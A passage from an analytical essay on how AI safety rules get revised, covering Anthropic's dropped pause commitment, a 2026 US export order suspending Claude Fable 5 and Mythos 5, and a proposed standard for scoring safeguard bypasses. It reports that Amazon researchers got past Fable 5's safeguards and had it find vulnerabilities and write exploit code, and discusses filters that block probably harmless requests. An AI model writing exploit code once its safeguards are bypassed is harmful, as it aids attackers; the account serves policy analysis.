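Williams and Freund prefer the last of these, because being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company won't keep. But they think Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, and that it should now push harder for regulation if it thinks only collective action can work. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and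 must undergo outside review only in narrow circumstances.

Their argument is convincing about honesty, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint. Ambiguous tests are a reason for a company to change how it measures ability, or to act earlier. Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition, which it could foresee in 2023. It was wrong to forecast that governments would step in.

### Eighteen days without Fable

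The US government reclassified a model much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving a foreign national access within the United States as an export.

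Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The developer Simon Willison ran a script to see when his access would end, and recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it ended about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions would last "until further notice". The law firm Greenberg Traurig called them the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

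#### What the report had found

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic called the behaviour "a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards". The filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In Anthropic's account, the Amazon method only got the model to do routine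 defensive work that the filters block out of caution.

The government seems to have asked whether anyone could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic asked what they would gain by it. Anthropic objected that the government's standard would stop nearly every new release, since no company can yet make a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed. The objection is strong, though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had run the comparison itself. The government had a case for acting first and checking later, because nobody can undo a successful cyberattack. That would justify a short restriction with stated grounds, but this one had no stated grounds and no end date.

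#### How access came back

Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", comprising more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the models, because it could approve Mythos users one by one.

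The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that the frontier AI landscape was back where it had been before the order, but the terms had changed. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

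The model's abilities were the same on 1 July as on 12 June, but Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the original order is harder to justify, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. A few days before the order ended, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

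The episode also affected OpenAI's new GPT-5.6, which the order did not name. OpenAI limited the model to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

#### A standard for next time

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score every such bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would get a mixed score. It added little, since weaker models could do the same, and it worked for few kinds of attack. But it was easy to use, since by Anthropic's description it mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

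The result would depend on how the scores combine, which the proposal leaves open. With invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Bypass | Added ability | Breadth | Ease | Findability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy but nearly useless | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Powerful but hard to use | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 48 |

Adding treats the two as equally serious. Multiplying is better here because a trick that gives no extra ability does little harm, however easy it is.

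### When does a revision follow the evidence?

A revision should at least come with published reasons, since nobody can check it without them. The Commerce Department's June order does not meet this minimum, while Anthropic and the EU's legislators explained their changes at some length. An explanation alone proves little, though, because people can write good reasons after they have made up their minds.

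A change in classification is more convincing if the decision-makers said in advance what would prompt it. The Commission has to do this for the high-risk list, because the Act fixes the tests for adding and removing a use. Anthropic did not do this for its pause commitment. If it had written in 2023 that it would reconsider the commitment unless a major government required similar safeguards by the end of 2025, version 3.0 would have looked like the policy working as planned. A company that can't foresee the reason for a change can still apply the old and new rules to its next model and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the change affected how that model was classified, and in which direction.

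It is hardest to check whether the people who revise a rule would loosen it as readily as they would tighten it. Suppose that each year new evidence shows that a scheme has wrongly permitted three systems and wrongly restricted three others. After ten years, a regulator who corrects only the wrong permissions will have closed 30 gaps and kept 30 needless restrictions. A company that corrects only the wrong restrictions will have done the opposite. Both could support every change with sound evidence, so the bias shows only in the record as a whole.

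By that standard, the EU's procedure for the high-risk list leans towards restriction. This gives companies that want a looser rule good reason to lobby legislators, who don't have to meet the Act's tests. Anthropic's record is more mixed than its critics suggest. It added a threshold in March 2025 and applied ASL-3 safeguards that May without proof that they were necessary. But its two clearest retreats, on insider security and the entry-level researcher threshold, came within weeks of a model for which the old rule mattered.
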